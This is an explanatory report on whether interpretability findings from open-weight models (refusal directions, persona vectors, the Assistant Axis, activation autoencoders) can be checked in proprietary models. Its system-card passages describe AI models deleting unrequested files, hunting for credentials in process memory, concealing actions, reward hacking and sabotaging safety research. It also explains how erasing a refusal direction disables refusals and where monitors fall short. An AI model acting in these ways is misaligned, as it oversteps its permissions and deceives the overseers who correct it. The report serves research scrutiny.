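# Developers' Unverifiable Statements That Open-Model Interpretability Findings Hold in Their Own Systems

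## What outside researchers can see of a proprietary model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how the network computes those probabilities, including which internal structures help produce a behaviour and how the behaviour changes when a researcher alters them. Outside researchers do most of this work on open-weight models because it requires access to the network's internals, and anyone can download, run and inspect these models. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are proprietary. Their developers train them, hold their weights, and let outsiders use them only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests).

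*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes a divided field in which companies study their own models in private, while academic groups study small open models and hope that the findings generalise. When an outside group finds a mechanism in an open-weight model, the developer of a proprietary model can check whether its own model has it too, but outsiders usually have no way to verify what the developer announces.

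### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from a particular prompt. At a given layer and token, the activations form a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the whole list.

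A researcher who wants to know how a model comes to refuse some requests might collect 100 that it refuses and 100 that it answers, run them all through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average each set. Subtracting the answered average from the refused average gives her a candidate for a "refusal direction". For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for answered ones, the difference would be (2, 0).

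A researcher can use a refusal direction, such as (2, 0), for probing and steering. To probe, she takes a new prompt, multiplies its activations entry by entry with the direction, and adds up the products. A prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5 and one with (1, 4) scores 2, so she predicts that the model will refuse the first. To steer, she adds the direction to the activations while the model processes a harmless request and checks whether the model now refuses, or subtracts it during a harmful request and checks whether the model now complies.

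Steering is stronger evidence than probing. A probe can succeed even if the direction it finds plays no part in refusal. For example, if refused requests tend to mention violence, the direction may only track violence. If adding and subtracting the direction switches refusals on and off, a researcher has shown that it helps produce the behaviour, which is what "mechanism" means in this field. Both experiments need access to the activations, and steering also requires overwriting them during a run.

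### Four levels of access

The access researchers need depends on the claim they are checking. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (limited internal information), white-box access (weights, activations and the ability to train the model further) and outside-the-box access (training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results). For claims about mechanisms, the useful levels to distinguish are text only, log-probabilities, white-box access, and weights together with training data.

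An outsider who sees only a model's text can test for the behaviour a mechanism should produce. Suppose the open-weight model's refusal direction also scores high on innocent questions about how to kill a computer process, and the model refuses those too. The outsider can put the same questions to a proprietary model. A refusal would be consistent with a similar direction, but also with many other internal arrangements. An answer could mean that the direction is missing or that the developer has patched this kind of question. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on them without fixing the flaw in its internal reasoning.

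Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, give more than one might expect. Chlenski and colleagues lay out why. Call the model's final-layer activations, after rescaling, $z$. Each token $t$ has its own vector of weights $u_t$, and its log-probability is

$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$$

where $C$ depends on the scores of the entire vocabulary, so an outsider holding a handful of log-probabilities cannot recover it. But $C$ is the same for every token. On a yes-or-no question it drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from the other:

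$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

The right-hand side is a probe score. An outside researcher can use it to learn how far the final activations lie along one direction, "yes" minus "no", without seeing the activations or the direction. Using only the API, she can then delete a sentence from the prompt and measure how the score changes, which shows how much that sentence causally affected the answer.

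Log-probabilities give an outsider only a narrow view of the model. Let $v$ be the yes-minus-no direction and $\Delta z$ the change in the activations. The score moves by $\|\Delta z\| \, \|v\| \cos(\Delta z, v)$, and the outsider sees only this product. If $v$ has length 1, a change of length 10 whose cosine with $v$ is 0.1 looks exactly like a change of length 1 that lines up perfectly. A change at right angles to $v$ is invisible, however large it is. The score also gives no separate information about the earlier layers, where our researcher found her refusal direction. An outsider can therefore use log-probabilities to test whether a sentence drives the answer, but not whether a particular direction carries it. Chlenski and colleagues say that such a measurement is not a complete internal mechanism, and their tests of mechanistic agreement between models (as opposed to agreement in predictions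 and in the effect of deletions) need access to the internals.

The refusal experiment requires white-box access. Casper and colleagues mark mechanistic interpretability as infeasible for black-box auditors and for grey-box auditors who get sampling probabilities. They mark it as feasible with white-box access and with "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters. A researcher can therefore look for a mechanism without owning the weights or having a copy of them.

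Researchers can't answer some questions from the weights alone. To test a claim that something in the training data caused a mechanism, a researcher may need the data itself, saved copies of the model from different points in training (checkpoints), or several training runs that differ only in random seed. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families whose developers publish data, training code and checkpoints along with the weights. Most open-weight models are released without at least some of these materials.

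### What the main APIs return now

Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that gives users its internal states. Outside researchers therefore work with the text an API returns and sometimes with log-probabilities, whose availability keeps changing.

Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments because, they write, neither exposes any log-probabilities to users. For GPT-5 this is a little too broad. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept requests for log-probabilities if the user switches reasoning off, while the original GPT-5 and its smaller versions return an error. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who tested several models found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the single most likely token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more, and the subtraction above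 requires two. Another user later got twenty from GPT-5.4, but not from its mini version.

The strongest models of the current generation no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs users to remove every log-probability setting unless reasoning is off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. It can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that those three still return log-probabilities, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

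Anthropic offers less. In its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers using Claude through software written for OpenAI's API, both log-probability fields are labeled "Ignored". The page describes only that compatibility layer, not the company's main API, but it agrees with what Chlenski and colleagues report about Claude in general. The main API does offer summaries of Claude's thinking, but these are text and so belong to the first level.

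Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, introduced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025 and announced that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, reported getting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and asked whether this was a bug. A reply said that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. The user who opened *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until the day of the post. Forum threads are weaker evidence than documentation, but this user copied out an error message stating that the model does not support the feature.

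### Three problems with research on closed models

Lack of access to a proprietary model's internals is only part of the problem for outside researchers. Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. They identify three ways such a system undermines conclusions about the language model inside it.

Proprietary models change or are withdrawn, which can make studies of them impossible to repeat. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can tell prime numbers from composites, on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the work. OpenAI has also scheduled several models in the GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 series to shut down in July and August 2026. Interpretability findings may not hold from one version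 to the next, because a model's internal state can shift abruptly even when the only change is more training data from similar sources. A refusal direction that a developer finds in one version may therefore be absent from the next. A developer could fix much of this by letting users choose an exact version and committing to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that offers this with assurances.

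The credit assignment problem is that a user of a product cannot tell which part of it produced an output. Besides the language model, the product may include a hidden system prompt, web search, other tools, an unknown method for choosing among likely tokens, and filters on inputs and outputs. For example, OpenAI explains in *Using GPT-5.6* that classifiers for cyber and biology misuse check the model's outputs as it generates them, and may pause or block a response. A blocked request can look like a refusal to an outsider, but it need not involve any refusal direction in the model. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable remedy at present. Developers could in principle host the language model without these additions, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3.

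The levels of access describe the information restriction problem, which affects even questions that sound purely behavioural. In one example, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's predictions respect the physical world, a researcher compares the probability it assigns to "leaves" (odd but possible) with the probability it assigns to "water" (impossible). The model's top answer is probably neither, so seeing only that answer does not allow the comparison. Asking the model to state its probabilities does not help, since the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computed.

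Michaelov and colleagues then go through the aims that a study might have and judge what each kind of model can support.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a system can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Generating candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating a model's behaviour | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
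| Comparing models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | Sometimes; may also need data or training code |

Their definition of "closed" is arguably too strict, since some APIs return log-probabilities, as they acknowledge. This somewhat softens the conclusions in the middle rows but doesn't change the last row, as the algebra above shows. An outsider can prove that a proprietary model is capable of some harmful behaviour, as in the first row, by producing a single transcript, but no transcript can prove that the model has a particular direction inside it.

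### Why developers withhold access

Michaelov and colleagues attribute the growing scarcity of information to competition, because these models are rival products and details about them are worth money. By contrast, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there will "always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the passage, call the claim unsubstantiated. Even if it is correct, it concerns source code and performance rather than internal mechanisms, which can differ between two models that perform identically.

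Security is a more serious reason to withhold the weights. Anyone with a copy can leak it, and the developer cannot get it back. Misuse is also a risk, because OpenAI's classifiers run alongside the model and anyone with the weights could run it without the classifiers. Both risks are strong reasons against publishing the weights but much weaker reasons against letting an auditor run a test on the developer's own machines. For such audits, Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that execute an analysis without releasing parameters, secure rooms for on-site research, and legal duties like those auditors in other industries already have. These measures reduce the risk of a leak without removing it, and someone has to build and staff the interfaces and rooms. When they wrote in early 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had used black-box access and limited documentation.

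An outside group can publish the refusal direction it found, along with the prompts, code and layer number, and any competent reader with enough computing power can repeat the experiment on the same open-weight model. The reader would have to work for the developer or get its permission to try the experiment on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

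## What developers have said about open-model findings in their own systems

Suppose a developer wanted to tell outsiders that the refusal direction from an open-weight model also exists in its own. It could choose among five kinds of statement, and an outsider would learn much more from some than from others:

- a full study of a named proprietary model, with the prompts, the layer, the steering strengths and the results
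- a result in a system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model
- a statement that it uses the method, for example to monitor its models, which implies that the method works well enough to be worth running but not how well
- a one-line confirmation, such as a sentence in a discussion section noting that the same thing happened in an internal model
- an informal remark by an employee in a talk, a podcast or a comment thread

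Anthropic has published a great deal about what goes on inside Claude, but it has seldom said whether a particular finding from Qwen or Llama holds there too, which is what an outsider would ask. The complaint that developers report internal checks selectively is therefore more accurate for Anthropic than the complaint that they give no detail, which is mostly wrong.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduces an automated way to find one. Given a trait's name, such as "evil", and a short description, the pipeline generates prompts that push a model toward or away from the trait. It then averages the activations for each set of responses and subtracts one average from the other, as in the refusal example. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program, who led the research, tested this on two small open-weight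 models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, mainly for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the vectors made the models discuss unethical acts, flatter the user and make things up.

Training on some datasets, such as maths problems with wrong answers, gives a model bad traits as a side effect. Subtracting the trait's persona vector after such training removed the trait but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training shifted the model less in that direction. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely fell. The vectors also predicted which samples from a large set of real conversations would make a model more sycophantic if it trained on them.

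Anthropic's announcement of persona vectors shows no results for Claude, but its conclusion begins with "Large language models like Claude" and describes persona vectors as a way to understand where models get their personalities. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had found an evil vector in Claude, which it did not claim.

Anthropic partly filled this gap in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It lists persona vectors among its recurring tools, refers to its earlier work for the method, and reports steering an early version of the model with them. The team collected transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive act and had the model continue from there many times.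 Adding the vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model stop to think more often and act destructively less often. A chart shows the size of each effect with 95% confidence intervals.

This experiment provides causal confirmation that persona vectors can steer a proprietary model. It confirms the method but not the 2025 findings, since it concerns rigour rather than evil, sycophancy or hallucination. It also leaves open whether adding a vector during training protects Claude as it protected Qwen and Llama, which was arguably the 2025 result with the most practical value.

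### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea from single traits to whole characters. Three of the five authors work at Anthropic. They prompted Gemma 2 27B (Google's open-weight family), Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, including a jester, an oracle and a ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, and the average activation over the responses that stayed in character became the vector for that role. The Assistant Axis runs from the average role to the model's ordinary helpful self:

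$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

They also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, it had evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts or tricksters at the other. The roles' alignment with this direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Similarity between the models fell quickly for the less important directions, and the third most important direction in Gemma was nearly at right angles to its counterparts in Qwen and Llama.

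Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and steering toward it made them harder to jailbreak with a role. Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its probe score along the axis, and $\tau$ is the floor for that score. If $v$ has length 1, the floor is 5 and the score is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the score to 5. If the score is 8, the minimum is 0 and the formula leaves $h$ unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four capability tests.

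Anthropic put the reduction at roughly 50% in its announcement. The discrepancy is harmless because the code and models are public and anyone can rerun the test. Anthropic also takes the axis's appearance in all three models as a sign of "something generalizable about how language models organize their character representations". The announcement gives no results for Claude, the model whose character Anthropic presumably cares about most.

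Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three models is a frontier model, and add that repeating the work on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models would help show how commonly used products represent the Assistant. The lead author was a fellow rather than an employee and may have had no access to Claude. Anthropic, however, has what it needs to compute the axis, which mostly involves averaging a set of vectors for "character archetypes". The Mythos Preview card describes extracting such vectors as well as trait vectors, but the destructive-action experiments use trait vectors instead.

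### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing that direction from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is an obvious finding for a developer to confirm or deny, since every large developer trains refusal into its products as a safeguard. Lu and colleagues cite the finding in one line, as earlier work on steering, and do not say whether it holds in Claude.

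The Mythos Preview card comes closest, though its experiment had a different purpose. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. In one Claude Code session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code, so it searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Anthropic reran the session while steering with a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code".

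Adding the feature suppressed the search, although one would expect it to make the model more reckless. This was often because the model flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Subtracting the feature also suppressed the search, but because the model never considered reading the memory and went about the task by ordinary means. In Anthropic's interpretation, strong activation of the feature engages "a guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides the action.

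At least one direction in a proprietary model produces refusals when researchers add enough of it. This fits with Arditi and colleagues' result but covers only half of it, in one transcript. To show that a single direction controls refusal in general, Anthropic would have to erase a direction and find that refusals disappear across a wide range of harmful requests. None of the works described here reports this for a production model, though a developer could have confirmed it in a footnote or a comment thread.

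### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. OpenAI found the best-known mechanism in 2025 in a proprietary model, GPT-4o. It used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning (further training on a narrow dataset) and found several "misaligned persona" features. Steering with one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The complaint about missing detail does not apply to OpenAI's paper, because it is a full study of a named proprietary model.

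Outside researchers then followed a similar procedure on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which provided a check on the closed-model result. They found similar features, including ones for villains and gaslighting, that became stronger in the misaligned versions.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* notes that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also taught it to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed prevented this. Anthropic explains both results by saying that the model infers what sort of character the Assistant is, and that cheating suggests malice unless the Assistant was asked to cheat.

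This explanation would fit well with a persona feature like the one in GPT-4o. But the passage summarises an earlier experiment on behaviour, without giving the version of Claude, the rate of misbehaviour or any measurement of activations. A reader learns that Claude can become misaligned in the same way as the other models, but not whether the same mechanism is responsible.

### Google DeepMind's work on Gemma and Gemini

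The large labs can no longer be sorted by the models they study, as they roughly could in 2024. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on Gemma 2 and released SAEs for it, partly so that others could replicate the work. OpenAI did most of its SAE research on GPT-2 and scaled up to GPT-4 for one large experiment. Anthropic worked on its own proprietary models, including Claude 3 Sonnet while it was in production. Since then, Anthropic staff and fellows have published work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis that used only open models, and Google DeepMind has moved some of its attention to Gemini.

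Nanda (2025) gave some of the reasons in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Neel Nanda leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which spent most of 2024 on SAEs. The team found that SAEs helped when researchers had no idea why a model was doing something and wanted hypotheses. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, SAEs performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes, the far simpler tools from the refusal example.

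In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nanda described one of these comparisons, in which the task was to detect a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak, including kinds of jailbreak the probe had not been trained on. When the interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9%, Nanda called it technically true but warned that people would be more impressed than they should be. The jailbroken models still represented the request as harmful but complied anyway, so a probe on an earlier layer could catch requests the models failed to refuse. Nanda thought probes took little enough compute to run on every request in production, but pointed out that attackers had not yet had much chance to beat them. As evidence that probes work on frontier models, he cited Hoagy Cunningham's work at Anthropic rather than anything on Gemini.

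DeepMind addressed Gemini directly in a January 2026 paper on probes for detecting misuse. It reported that existing probes performed poorly when inputs shifted from short to long, and that the research informed probes now running in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This statement that a method is in use is better than most because DeepMind also reported a failure. It does not settle whether the features that DeepMind's SAEs found in Gemma also exist in Gemini, which is a separate question from whether a probe trained on Gemini works.

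The least detailed statement is a remark from Nanda's talk. He said his team had been looking through the reinforcement learning transcripts from Gemini 3's training and there was "a lot of weird stuff in there". He gave no examples or counts. The remark is also about text the model produced, so even a much more detailed version might not have revealed anything about a mechanism.

Anthropic's "Circuits Updates" are collections of short notes from its interpretability team, some of which report experiments on Claude. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. An outsider who cites a note as confirmation that a mechanism exists in Claude is therefore relying on it more heavily than Anthropic recommends.

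### Natural-language autoencoders

The strongest evidence against the complaint about missing detail is a method that Anthropic developed on Claude and then released for open models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. The first model, the activation verbalizer (AV), receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), sees only the description and tries to reproduce $h$. Training minimises the average squared error:

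$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(AV(h))\|^2$$

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is less accurate. The score is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction recovers, where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after a warm-up on ordinary text summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

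Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name the models they studied: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one case from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly included the idea that the user was "really" a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

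They also report that the descriptions contain invented details, such as a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty, although the general theme is usually right. When they edited a description of a planned rhyme and steered Opus 4.6 with the result, the rhyme changed only about half the time.

Outsiders can download the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, or try them on a public website. This lets them check whether the method works in general, find its weaknesses, and judge how far to trust a description. They cannot apply it to Opus 4.6, so they still have to take Anthropic's word for the story of the Russian reply.

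### Selective reporting inside a detailed system card

Much of the long white-box section of the Mythos Preview card is unflattering to the model or the methods. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and selected features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. During training, it periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features rose above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded those where the feature was active for ordinary reasons, such as the model reading fiction about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

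In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign that it recognised a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some awareness, most of it unspoken. Among about 2,700 turns from real internal use, seven showed some awareness. Anthropic also built a probe for this kind of awareness but admits that it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. According to the card, the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so the team could not easily trace a change in behaviour to particular features.

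Anthropic ran all of these analyses on early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that the behaviours may not represent the final version. It also used the activation verbalizer throughout, before it had published how to train one, so for about a month outsiders could read the tool's descriptions but could not examine the tool, even on an open model.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), written outside Anthropic, makes the best case that Anthropic reported its results selectively in the Mythos Preview card. The paper compares which tools Anthropic applied to which episodes. One tool is a set of emotion vectors that Anthropic developed in a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model wrote stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and researchers recorded its activations on those stories. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports emotion vectors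 for the destructive actions. For failed tasks that ended in reward hacking, it reports emotion vectors but no SAE features. For two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, it reports SAE features and verbalizer output but no emotion vectors.

Peiris argues that this pattern obscures the important question of whether emotion vectors pick out something that drives the model's behaviour or only reflect the kind of situation the model is in, which people happen to describe in emotional language. The results the card does report are hard to reconcile with a simple emotional explanation. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, yet activation of a "desperation" vector rose before reward hacking. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during the concealment episodes while the SAE features for concealment were strongly active, a monitor based on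 emotion vectors would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

Anthropic could run the test with tools it has already used on this model, and Peiris acknowledges that it may have done so without reporting the result. This charge is much better founded than a general complaint about secrecy because Peiris identifies the episodes, the missing measurement and the result that would support each side. An outsider could make it only because Anthropic had published so much.

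In the summary of its later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it acts recklessly. This extends a finding from Mythos Preview to a newer model in half a sentence. The summary has to be brief, but it gives no method or numbers, so critics who read only the summary have less to examine.

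The statements about Claude, and Nanda's remark about Gemini, compare as follows.

| Statement | Made by | Model named | Method given | Number given | Failures reported | Data or code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors for rigour reduce destructive actions | Anthropic, system card | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, in a chart | Yes | No |
| Autoencoders put activations into words | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training code; trained autoencoders for open models only |
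| Training on cheating causes broad misalignment | Anthropic, summary of a theory | "Claude", no version | In outline | No | No | No |
| The model is aware that its reckless acts are transgressive | Anthropic, summary of a system card | Claude Mythos 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Training transcripts contain "weird stuff" | Nanda, talk | Gemini 3 | In outline | No | No | No |

The Assistant Axis and the refusal direction have no rows because none of these statements claims either for a proprietary model.

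### A negative result about the tools

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from the Anthropic Fellows program and Anthropic published *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study that reflects badly on tools Anthropic relies on. They asked whether reading a model's activations helps predict its behaviour. They built a pipeline, CHIVE, which looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to thousands of prompts and then investigates it by editing the prompt.

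In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names had caused the error, and anyone can verify this without examining the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to quiz Claude Opus 4.8. Opus read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a true cause if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false one if the shift was at most 15 points. In some runs, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder, or an activation oracle,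 which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools did better than reading the transcript alone. This result held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, with different settings, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to optimise the prompts. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal claim in only 0.6% of cases.

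Writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what their findings imply for the company's own system cards, in which they note that Anthropic frequently uses tools like these. A claim that the model viewed a workaround as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it viewed the workaround as forbidden. They conclude that such causal claims are "suggestive evidence" at most when they rest on the output of these tools. They also point out that most case studies in the cards don't compare the tools' results with what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript alone. They check four published successes of the autoencoders in a similar way, including the Russian reply, and find that Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour.

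The study casts doubt on only part of the Mythos Preview card. Karvonen and colleagues barred the tools from changing activations because that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome the tools were supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against inferring a motive from a feature or a description, but not against the steering experiments with persona vectors. The behaviours in the quiz were also simpler than those in system cards. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than one that misreads a parameter name, though the blog post calls the result "not an encouraging sign" for the harder cases.

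In the main tests, the tools read activations from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B. Claude served only as investigator and predictor. The code, models and data are public, but the study did not test whether the tools do any better on Claude's activations.

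## What it means for a finding to hold in another model

If Anthropic announced that the refusal direction from open-weight models "holds in Claude", outsiders would still have to ask what exactly held. The sentence could mean any of four things:

- Claude behaves the same way, for example by refusing innocent questions about how to kill a computer process
- Claude responds the same way to an intervention, such as deleting a sentence from the prompt
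- Claude has a direction with the same function, so that adding it produces refusals and erasing it removes them
- Claude has the same circuit, meaning that the parts that compute the direction and the parts that act on it are connected as they are in the open-weight model

Outsiders can test for the behaviour and sometimes for the response to an intervention, but only Anthropic can look for the direction or the circuit.

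Directions with the same function in two models can consist of different numbers. Suppose the refusal direction is (2, 0) in one model. In another model, trained from different starting weights, it might be (0, 3), and adding (2, 0) to that model's activations would change something unrelated. Models also differ in the number of entries in their activation vectors, so it may be impossible to add one model's direction to another's activations. A developer therefore has to compute the direction from its own model's activations. Calling the result "the same direction" can only mean that the same method produced a vector with the same effects.

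The claim that two models share a circuit is stronger still, because both can have a refusal direction but compute it differently. One model might compute it from violent words, and another from an estimate of what the user intends. Both would refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a researcher could switch off refusals in both by erasing the refusal direction. But they would respond differently to a crime novel or to a harmful request in polite language, and a safeguard built around one model's circuit might fail in the other.

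### Five axes of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes a model as the product of an architecture, a set of starting weights and a training dataset, and asks what could justify extending a finding from one model to another. Developers rarely disclose the architecture or training data of a proprietary model, so an outsider often can't tell how much it differs from an open model.

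Trott borrows his answer from neurophysiology. Researchers in that field generalise about types of cell by comparing what the cells do, when they are active and what they connect to, even though no two brains have identical wiring. He proposes five axes along which parts of two language models might correspond. For the refusal direction, a developer's confirmation on each axis would mean the following.

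| Axis | What a confirmation would assert | What the developer would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some direction in the model switches refusals on and off, wherever it is | Activations, with steering |
| Positional | The direction works at the same layer, or at the same fraction of the model's depth | The same experiment at many layers |
| Developmental | The direction appears at a similar point in training | Saved checkpoints |
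| Relational | The direction interacts with other parts of the model in the same way | The parts that feed it and the parts that read it |
| Configurational | The direction has a similar geometry, such as the same angles to other known directions | Weights or activations across many concepts |

The functional axis is the minimal standard, and Trott thinks it is probably the only one strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other axes makes the identification more convincing. His best example is the induction head. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. These heads agree on four of the five axes, since they perform the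 same function, sit at similar relative depths, arise at similar points in training and always work with a head that looks one token back.

Trott then tested the positional and developmental axes in about the easiest case possible. He took four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times on the same data with different random seeds. In each he looked for heads that attend to the previous token. If $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ sends from token $i$ to the token before it, the head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is the average share:

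$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

A head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the preceding token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8, the average. Trott computed the score at 16 points in training. In models of every size, heads with high scores emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between seeds of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their scores peaked higher.

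The location of the heads was much less regular. Even in the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. These models shared their architecture and training data, unlike a Llama model and a Claude model. So if a developer looked for a refusal direction only at the layer where outsiders had found it in an open model, and reported finding nothing, that would be weak evidence that the developer's own model lacks one.

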